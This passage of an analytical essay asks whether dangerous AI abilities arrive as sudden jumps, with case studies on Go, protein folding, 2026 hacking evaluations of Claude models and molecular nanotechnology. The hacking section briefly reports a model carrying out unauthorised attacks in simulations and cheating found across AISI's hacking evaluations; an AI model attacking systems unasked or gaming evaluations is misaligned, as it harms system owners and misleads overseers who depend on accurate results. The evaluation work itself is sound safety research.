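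The larger jump came afterwards. Christiano estimates that DeepMind's best system of 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. (He calls it AlphaZero, but the paper he cites describes AlphaGo Zero.) At 200 points a year, that is sixteen years of progress in five, which put the system eleven years ahead of schedule. He attributes at least two of those years to more computing power during play, and notes that games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences. He revised his estimate from about five years ahead at the start of the discussion to ten at the end.

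This is a substantial concession, since a ten-year jump would roughly meet AI Impacts' minimum for reporting. Yudkowsky would probably estimate a larger jump. He suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight to make the result look predictable, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 were as strong as their amateur ranks suggested. Christiano replied that the graph was older than AlphaGo and that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo rating.

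Christiano attributes most of the jump to investment. Individuals or small teams had written the earlier programs, and DeepMind put a large group of engineers on a problem that had received very little money. He expects such jumps when a big laboratory enters a neglected field, but not when many companies are already spending as much as they can, which he thinks will be the case for AI powerful enough to transform the world.

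Whether investment can explain the gap depends on how much progress increases with investment. Suppose DeepMind's team was ten times as large as earlier ones and worked for three years. If progress rises in proportion to team size, the team did the equivalent of thirty years of earlier work. If progress rises with the square root of team size, it did about nine and a half years' worth. The observed gain lies between the two, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had a graph of Go ratings against spending to show which is closer. Christiano predicted that such a graph would look smooth, and Yudkowsky made no prediction.

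Chess offers a partial check, because developers had worked on it much harder than on Go. Yudkowsky guessed that chess ratings would rise faster around Deep Blue, level off, and jump again when DeepMind's programs arrived. AI Impacts found no jump in those ratings equal to ten years of earlier progress. This favours Christiano's view of well-funded fields, although AI Impacts would not have counted a jump equal to only a few years of progress.

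AlphaGo had little economic effect. Professionals soon began to train with strong Go programs and changed their opening moves, but no industry depended on the game. The case is therefore better evidence about how fast an ability can improve than about the effects of that improvement.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994 researchers have tested programs that predict these shapes in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, so the teams cannot look up the answers.

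CASP's main score compares the predicted position of each amino acid with its position in the experimental structure:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 40% of its amino acids within one ångström, 70% within two, 90% within four and all of them within eight scores 75. Researchers informally regarded a prediction scoring about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

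On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins in the contest was 92.

AlphaFold 2 astonished many specialists, but a line through the best scores of 2016 and 2018 would have given a forecast of nearly 80 for 2020. Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and the size of AlphaFold 2's jump depends on whether a forecaster accepts that trend. If the best score had been rising by one point a year before 2016, the gain of about 20 points by 2018 put the 2018 score 18 years ahead of the earlier trend. At the new rate of ten points a year, the next 27 points put the 2020 score less than a year ahead.

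Yudkowsky thinks that AlphaFold 2, unlike its predecessor, was good enough to begin replacing experiments, and that nobody else had something 90% as good beforehand. The results support both claims. DeepMind put the typical error in AlphaFold 2's prediction of a protein's backbone at about 1 ångström, and the next-best team's at 2.8. Yudkowsky also thinks the pieces of the method existed across the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

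That lead was short. A university group led by David Baker published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, about eight months after the contest results. It used ideas DeepMind had described publicly and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

AlphaFold 2 quickly affected laboratory work. One group had spent about ten years trying to interpret its measurements of a bacterial-type membrane protein, and solved the structure within an hour of seeing AlphaFold 2's prediction. In July 2021 DeepMind and a European institute published about 350,000 predicted structures, and a year later they had published more than 200 million. Experimenters had worked out fewer than 200,000 over the previous fifty years.

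Medicine has changed more slowly. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years from the first research to approval, and finding the structure of its target takes one of them. Predicting the structure instantly would then save about 8% of the time. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, often because they do not help patients or are unsafe, and researchers cannot predict that from the shape of one protein. Part of the delay in developing drugs is the time it takes to see how a disease responds, though Yudkowsky blames regulation.

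Christiano said in 2021 that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. Only a project worth far more than it cost would surprise him, and even a tenfold return would not if people had picked the case because it succeeded. Biologists' use of AlphaFold 2's predictions since then suggests that he guessed too low, though nobody has a reliable figure for their value.

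### When a threshold comes as a surprise

In each case, something improved gradually before the change in kind. The cases differed in whether anyone was measuring that improvement and whether they knew which value mattered.

| Case | Quantity that mattered | Who could follow it | Time to large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Lift, control, and engine power relative to drag | The Wrights, from late 1901 | About 11 years |
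| Reactor | The reproduction factor, k | Fermi's team | Under 3 years |
| Go | Strength relative to the best humans | Anyone who followed the ratings | Small outside the game |
| Protein folding | Accuracy relative to experiments | Anyone who followed CASP, every two years | Months in laboratories, longer in medicine |

Fermi's team knew from theory that the threshold was exactly 1, and they could measure how close they were with an instrument. In 1901 Wilbur Wright was using the wrong value for a constant, and his forecast was out by 48 years. In Go and protein folding, the quantity and the threshold were public, but the rate of progress changed when a well-funded laboratory joined. Outsiders saw that laboratory's results only at widely spaced matches and contests.

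Christiano is right that all four had precursors from which a well-placed observer could have learned a great deal. But Yudkowsky is also right that the precursors often had little effect of their own, so people who watched only for effects would have had almost no warning. The cases also give Yudkowsky some support on speed, since one laboratory twice moved years ahead of its rivals.

Others in the 2021 discussions disagreed about how much we can learn from such history. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the effect of a first prototype depends on the physics of that particular technology, so nobody should estimate the power of the first nuclear bomb from the first steam engine or telescope. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that physicists had good reason to expect a jump from nuclear weapons, because the weapons relied on entirely new physics. He saw nothing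 comparable in AI, so he would start from the observation that jumps are rare.

Shah's argument is a reason to think a jump less likely, but it does not let researchers forecast one as Fermi could. For most dangerous AI abilities, they have neither a theory that gives the threshold nor an agreed measure of the distance to it, so their position is closer to Wilbur Wright's before the wind tunnel.

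The long delays before the aeroplane and the reactor had large effects may also be a poor guide to AI. Manufacturers first had to build better aircraft, and the government had to build Hanford. AlphaFold 2 was software, and within two years of the contest anyone with an internet connection could look up its predictions for nearly every known protein.

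## Hacking: what the 2026 evidence shows

In the 2021 thread that produced Gwern's question, another participant forecast that sometime between 2020 and 2050, language models would do significant security analysis of the software people were using in 2020. The participant expected smooth improvement on toy problems, then a change that would look "a lot like 'flicking a switch'" in retrospect. The participant also guessed that Christiano's side would mostly agree, but would find it odd to look at AI alone. Someone who measured the productivity of the whole security industry, including its people and older tools, might see no sudden change.

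Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. No other dangerous ability has been measured so often around the time it appeared. People still disagree about whether the model's hacking skill was a jump, largely because they looked at different abilities, model versions and tests.

### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI warns against confusing the two, because a model can be good at the first but bad at the second. One example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was good at finding weaknesses but almost never managed to write an exploit without help.

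The same Anthropic researchers say the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute its skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, the skill was a by-product, and Christiano's argument for smooth progress is less reassuring about it.

### The Firefox test

Anthropic's clearest comparison between the two models uses weaknesses in the Firefox 147 web browser that Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers first asked Opus 4.6 to exploit weaknesses it had found in the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They then turned the task into a standard test, in which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times.

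According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, each model had 250 attempts in the standard test, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. An attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for running code of the model's choosing. The table converts the system card's percentages into counts.

| Model | No progress | Partial control | Full success | Average score |
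|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 239 | 11 | 0 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 212 | 36 | 2 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40 | 29 | 181 | 78% |

Full successes rose about ninetyfold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the average score, which includes partial credit, rose about tenfold. Partial credit therefore makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it, whereas it did remove the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

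Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes used the same two bugs, which the model picked out whichever group of crashes it started from. It exploited four different bugs across the main test and a second version without those two, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The improvement is fourfold when counted by distinct bugs rather than successes. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models in the second version.

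Sonnet 4.6 did better when the researchers removed the two best bugs. After reading a few of its attempts, they suspected that it could already recognise those bugs as promising but wasted effort on them because it could not exploit them. This looks like the missing-part mechanism, with the skill to exploit a bug as the missing part.

The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The results show a jump in only one stage of an attack on Firefox.

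### Early stages and complete exploits

Other tests let researchers compare progress on an early stage with progress on the whole task. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows. A fix shows what was wrong with the old version, which many users are still running. The models first had to make the old version crash, which proves they have found the weakness, and then build a working exploit.

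Carlini and colleagues also ran models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. The table compares Mythos Preview with another Claude model in each test.

| Test | Other model | Early stage: other model, Mythos Preview | Complete task: other model, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Firefox fixes | Opus 4.8 | 11, 14 crashes | 2, 8 exploits |
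| 21 Windows fixes | Opus 4.8 | 15, 18 crashes | 0, 8 exploits |
| About 7,000 starting points | Opus 4.6 | about 250–275, 595 crashes at the two lowest levels | 0, 10 at the highest level |

In all three tests, the models differ much more on the complete task than on the early stage. On the Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview turned 8 of its 14 crashes into exploits and Opus 4.8 turned 2 of its 11, so most of the difference between them came from the last stage. An evaluator who tracked only crashes would have seen the count rise from 2 with Opus 4.5 to 11 with Opus 4.8 and 14 with Mythos Preview, with no sign that Mythos Preview was unusual.

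Two sets of tests from overlapping groups of researchers show the same contrast. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known weaknesses, and Mythos Preview scored 83% while Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Its successor, ExploitGym, tests whether models can produce working exploits for 898 weaknesses. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. When the researchers also counted successes through a weakness other than the intended one, the totals were 226 and 36.

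ExploitBench shows where models get stuck. Its 16 points, described in an earlier section, fall into five levels. All the models could trigger the weaknesses, but among Claude models, only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress at the next level. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the protective barrier at the level after that, and it reached full control on 21 of the 41 weaknesses. No other model reached full control with the standard tools, though one did twice with its developer's private tools.

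Anthropic ran the Claude models in most of these tests, and it benefits commercially if they look capable. But university researchers designed ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's results and transcripts.

One measure shows no comparable break from trend. Cheng and colleagues tested models on twelve smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and added up the simulated money each model could steal. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The researchers estimate that this total has doubled every 0.7 months for Claude models since Opus 4.5. At that rate, a 75% increase takes about 17 days. But the test has only twelve contracts, so a single large one can greatly change the total.

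The time it takes to develop an exploit may matter most to defenders. The Firefox fixes were typically public for 19 days before they were released to users. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 weaknesses took attackers a month or more to exploit. A user who installed updates every few weeks was safe from most of those attacks, but would not be safe from an attacker who needed a day. Even if the time needed to develop an exploit had fallen smoothly, this protection would disappear quickly once that time became shorter than the wait for an update.

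### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

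The formula for tasks with equally hard, independent steps can turn each average into a predicted number of complete attacks.

| Model | Average steps | Accuracy per step implied by the average | Complete attacks predicted | Complete attacks observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

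Both models completed fewer attacks than the formula predicts. Chance could explain either result on its own, but if the formula were right, the two models together would complete three or fewer attacks only about one time in twenty.

Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered about 220 steps in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18 steps each, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average. Under the formula, failed attempts should have stopped after 13 or 14 steps on average. The model seems to have got through the early steps more reliably than the formula assumes, then met something harder past the halfway point.

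This pattern would make sense if some steps are much harder than others. The 32 steps require different skills, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones. One milestone may stop most attempts, as the single hard step did in the earlier example. Ten attempts and a rounded average are too little data to identify that milestone, but AISI could look for it by starting models just beyond each one.

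A model may also stop because it runs out of budget, whereas the formula assumes that it stops because it has made an error. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off:

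average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b differ between models. If b were 4, a model that averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens would average 20 with a billion. It would need ten thousand times the original 100 million tokens to average 32, so more tokens alone would not have brought a model like Opus 4.6 to the end. But a model that already finishes some attempts may finish many more with a few times as many tokens.

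AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still beat the first by at least the observed margin about one time in five. Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, provides better evidence of improvement, because the first version could not complete it and the newer one did so three times. AISI concludes that an ability can jump noticeably between versions of the same model, without a new release.

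The average number of steps completed was the most useful of these figures as a warning. Opus 4.6 was already averaging half the steps in February, when no model had yet completed the whole attack. But a well-protected company would be harder to defeat than The Last Ones, because the models in the test started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

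### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building. Models' scores on it had risen in a straight line since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

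A seven-month jump is far below the ten-year minimum in AI Impacts' definition. But someone planning defences from the trend would have expected a model this capable in November 2026, and it arrived in April. The interval around the November date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. The trend line is also a weak guide to what should have happened next, because it was fitted to little more than a year of models.

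Measures of general ability show less of a break from the trend. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, found Mythos Preview close to trend on a general capability index. Anthropic's own general index bends upwards at Mythos Preview, but the size of the bend varied widely when the company changed the data or the method. In AISI's calculation from METR's time horizons for software tasks, including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

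Marcus's finding and Epoch AI's can both be right, because a general index averages many abilities. If general improvements produced the hacking skill, as Carlini and colleagues believe, ordinary progress on the general measure came with an unusually large gain in a dangerous ability. Gwern argued in 2021 that this could happen, and Mythos Preview is the best evidence so far that it does.

Some critics doubted the jump because GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. Epoch AI found that this was partly because some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. This explanation fits AISI's results, since GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested each completed The Last Ones three times in ten.

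The other reason is that several tests had become too easy. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of the 40 competition hacking puzzles in Cybench, and it solved each one in all ten attempts.

Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a disaster. This is reassuring about GPT-5.5 and similar models, but it is little evidence about the stronger April version, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

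### More weaknesses found, and more money spent looking

It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was also a jump in the ability to find weaknesses. Epoch AI counted the serious weaknesses reported at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the credits that Anthropic gave its partners, described earlier, could explain much of the increase.

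Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A company could therefore have reported a striking discovery by paying for more runs, without using a better model.

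Earlier models may already have been good at this work. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because recognising a known weakness can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The other case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity weakness and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Those tools may have already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it had few easily found weaknesses left, and the result may not apply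 to ordinary software.

Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of weakness. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this work is probably mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which weaknesses matter. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a weakness is real. The jump in the ability to build exploits may therefore have made the model's reports of weaknesses more useful, by saving people time checking them, even if the model was only slightly better at finding weaknesses.

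To settle the question, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same unexamined software with the same budget. According to Epoch AI, the best models have already saturated every benchmark it knows of for finding weaknesses in source code.

### How fast the trend is moving

AISI tracks hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, but defines it as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

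In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Even before Mythos Preview appeared, a forecaster using the November estimate would have expected dangerous abilities too late.

The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

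AISI could not measure how far ahead Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were because its tasks were too short. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

A fixed limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because it holds back new models more than old ones. AISI found that until late 2025 extra budget rarely changed a model's results on hacking tasks, because models soon got stuck. Since November 2025, the best models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

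AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, makes this point about AI agents generally. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days when agents had 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days otherwise. AISI concludes that the doubling rate depends partly on the token budget the evaluator chooses. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks.

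#### Later models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks, it finished 36.7% of its attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The modest gain over Mythos Preview doesn't show the faster progress that Grace found after many historical jumps, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single model released two months after Mythos Preview.

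Open models, which anyone can download and run, have been catching up. In July AISI found that a leading one matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. That put it 4 to 7 months behind the best models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If the newer gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models at its level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A model well ahead of the trend may take longer to match. AISI and its American counterpart also evaluated Kimi K3, another open model, in July and found that it still trailed the leading closed models.

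AISI's more recent work is mostly about how models behave. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. How often a model attacks without being asked can change even if its ability does not. AISI had also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model succeeded before they count the success. As of late October, AISI had not devoted a blog post to updating the hacking trend it published in May.

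### Which measures jumped, and whether anyone expected it

The ability to build complete exploits jumped between February and April 2026. Full successes on the Firefox test rose from 0.8% to 72.4% in about two months. On Ord's constant-failure model, that rise takes almost four doublings of the time horizon, or about 16 months at one doubling every four months, so steady improvement over many steps is not enough to explain it. The missing-part mechanism fits better, especially since nearly all the successes came from two bugs. AISI, an independent group, also found a break, though a less dramatic one, when it saw its first complete attacks on The Last Ones.

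The same models improved much less abruptly at crashing programs and at completing part of an attack. General measures changed little or by an uncertain amount, and nobody has separated the model's contribution to finding weaknesses from that of the money spent. The 2021 participant described a similar pattern, with smooth progress on the simpler problems and a sudden change at the end. But a forecast with a thirty-year range was too imprecise to use for deciding when to prepare.

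People who followed the trends closely did not foresee the timing either. Mythos Preview exceeded both of AISI's estimates, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that hacking abilities were advancing much faster than the government had expected. The accounts by Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI contain no dated forecast of the jump in exploit-building.

Opus 4.6 had already shown weaker versions of these abilities. It had written two working exploits in several hundred attempts, gained partial control in about one attempt in seven on the later test, and could get halfway through AISI's simulated attack. This supports Christiano's expectation that weaker versions come first, but the weaker version gave about two months' notice, and its success rate was low enough for most people to dismiss.

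ExploitBench could have made the warning clearer, because it would have shown Opus 4.6 reaching a level that earlier Claude models had not. But its designers published it only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no earlier public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do.

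## Nanotechnology: an ability with no agreed curve

Forecasters have much less to go on for nanotechnology than for hacking, because nobody has yet built a machine of the kind in question.

In the AI debate, "nanotechnology" means machines that would build objects with atomic precision, though the word now also covers many ordinary products, such as sunscreens that contain very small particles. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called these machines assemblers and imagined them making almost anything, including more assemblers. His later book *Nanosystems* (1992) set out the physics of a desktop factory. Its smallest arms would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, and larger arms would join the results into bigger parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves, quotes Drexler's estimate that building a car from molecules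 would take ten levels of assembly if each part consisted of a thousand smaller ones.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains letters in which Drexler explains why such a factory would be productive. An arm one metre long whose tip moves at a metre per second can make about one movement per second, while an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can make about a million. A kilogram of tiny machines could therefore process far more material per hour than a kilogram of large ones.

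### Why people expect a threshold

Drexler estimated in 1986 that an assembler able to copy itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as saying that, at a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes. With unlimited materials and energy, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours. If the machines were mostly carbon, their total weight would reach a kilogram in less than sixteen hours.

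This growth happens only if the reproduction factor, k, is above 1, so that each assembler makes more than one working copy before it breaks down. Suppose an assembler lasts long enough to build m copies, each copy takes n placements of atoms or molecules, and a single misplaced piece ruins the copy. If e is the chance of an error in each placement, then:

k = m × (1 − e)^n

The table uses ten copies per assembler and a billion placements per copy.

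| Errors per billion placements | Copies that work | k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 37% | 3.7 |

At ten errors per billion, about 2,200 assemblers would be needed to produce one working copy, and they would remain of interest only in the laboratory, but at two errors per billion they would multiply.

Real designs would include spare parts, so a copy could survive some errors. That would make the threshold easier to reach but also sharper. If a copy still worked with up to 100 errors, k would rise from below 0.1 to about 5 as the average number of errors per copy fell from 130 to 100. Correcting errors during copying would also help. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review for the American government, explains that parts that assemble themselves have no such correction, so almost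 no finished product works once it has enough parts. Factories and living cells avoid this by removing bad parts before the next stage.

To copy itself unaided, an assembler must also be able to make every kind of part it contains. Suppose it can make all but one, and chemists supply a hundred of the missing part each day. The number of assemblers then grows by at most a hundred a day. If someone finds a way for the assembler to make that part too, the number can double every thousand seconds. In Drexler's factory design, no single device can copy itself, but all of them together can build another factory. Someone who tested each device separately could therefore miss the point at which the factory can copy itself.

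The supply of parts also explains why some systems that copy themselves are harmless. In 2017 researchers at New York University reported a pattern made of flat pieces of DNA that produced more than seven million copies of itself in 24 cycles of heat and ultraviolet light, multiplying by about 1.9 each cycle. But the pattern only joined pieces that the researchers had already made, so the copying would have stopped when those ran out. Bacteria copy themselves from simple chemicals. An assembler would differ from bacteria mainly in the range of materials it could use and the things it could build.

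Drexler later gave up the idea of free-floating machines that copy themselves. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he describes systems without self-replication as a simpler and more efficient route to molecular manufacturing. A factory that makes another factory on command still has a reproduction factor above 1, but its owners would control the materials and instructions.

### Smalley's objections

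Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that these are objections to mechanosynthesis, which means building molecules by moving reactive pieces into position, and not to self-replication.

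In the letters that Baum presents, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes do precise chemistry without holding each atom separately, and so do ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells. The atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine needs to position only the molecule.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and how they would work. The enzymes he knew needed water, and the water-based chemistry of life cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. If Drexler meant an equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, because it had "eluded us for centuries".

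Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring each molecule only to its intended partner, preventing most unwanted reactions, and designers would avoid any reaction that gave the wrong product. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the right one, and that very few reactions might work reliably.

Smalley's argument about water was too broad. The National Research Council describes a protein complex in photosynthesis that works at a boundary with a very strong electric field rather than in water. In a 2004 letter in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water. But his reply did not show how many reactions are usable. A factory might need dozens of reactions,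 each with an extremely low error rate, and experimenters had tested very few.

The National Research Council reached a similar position in 2006. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found feasibility hard to judge because so few of the main ideas had been demonstrated. Researchers could model the necessary tools on a computer but could not build them, and showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. The Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such factories, or the best research path towards them. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the review as better than earlier official reports.

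### What experimenters can do now

Scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip over a surface, come closest to placing individual atoms. In 1990 IBM researchers used one to write the company's initials in xenon atoms. The National Research Council notes that many such experiments moved metal atoms on a smooth metal surface, and that the resulting structures held together weakly and only at very low temperatures. Other groups did more useful chemistry. One used a probe to carry out every step of a simple reaction, and in 2004 an Australian project put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2025 a team in Sydney reported a quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms, made with a later version of the same method. The two phosphorus results don't provide a trend in the number of atoms, because the researchers were trying to make a better processor,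 not a larger structure.

Attempts at Drexler's own kind of chemistry have gone slowly. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. Its researchers planned to place carbon atoms on diamond, build complex structures, and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as the physicist could find, nearly all their publications were theoretical. The one experimental team abandoned diamond after ten months because the surface was so hard to image that they could not tell whether a placement had worked. They moved to silicon, where they made a tiny mechanical switch.

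One of the collaboration's computer simulations examined a tool that would put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then pull away. The tool has to bond to the carbon to carry it, so releasing it can be difficult. The version with germanium atoms failed four times out of five because the carbon came away with the tool, and the version with silicon failed every time. This is close to Smalley's "sticky finger" problem. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool worked every time, but no experiment has settled the matter.

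If the earlier simulation was right, the tool would place ten pairs in a row about once in ten million attempts. To reach two errors per billion, its designers would have to cut the error rate by a factor of 400 million, which would take about 29 years if they halved it every year. But this calculation is not based on a real trend, since no laboratory has ever measured the error rate of a diamond-building tool.

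Other groups do positional chemistry with molecules that move in a liquid. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, carries it to another position and releases it when the chemists change conditions such as acidity. The arm only moves the same cargo between two fixed positions and doesn't build anything. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* knew of two or three companies that were still pursuing mechanosynthesis. No published experiment has used mechanosynthesis to build a working part of an assembler.

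DNA origami is better at making large and complicated shapes. Researchers design short strands of DNA that fold a long strand into a chosen shape, such as a cube or a flask. By 2017 a German group could join these shapes into structures more than a billion times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, and in 2022 it reported a rotary motor. These structures are much softer than diamond and usually work in salty water. Researchers judge them by size, shape and the share that fold correctly, none of which measures how well they could guide a chemical reaction.

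Protein design is the area that AI has most clearly improved. After AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of natural proteins, researchers used related methods to design new ones, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. In 2025 his group reported new enzymes for a reaction with several steps. The same year, another American group used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses can multiply only by using the machinery of a living cell. All of these successes are in biological chemistry, where evolution has provided many working examples to learn from, but nature has no examples of a diamond factory.

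### Why these results do not form a curve

A forecaster could graph the number of atoms microscopists place correctly, the size of the structures DNA researchers build, and the share of protein designs that work. To combine these graphs into one measure of progress towards an assembler, the forecaster would need to know which abilities an assembler requires and how much of each.

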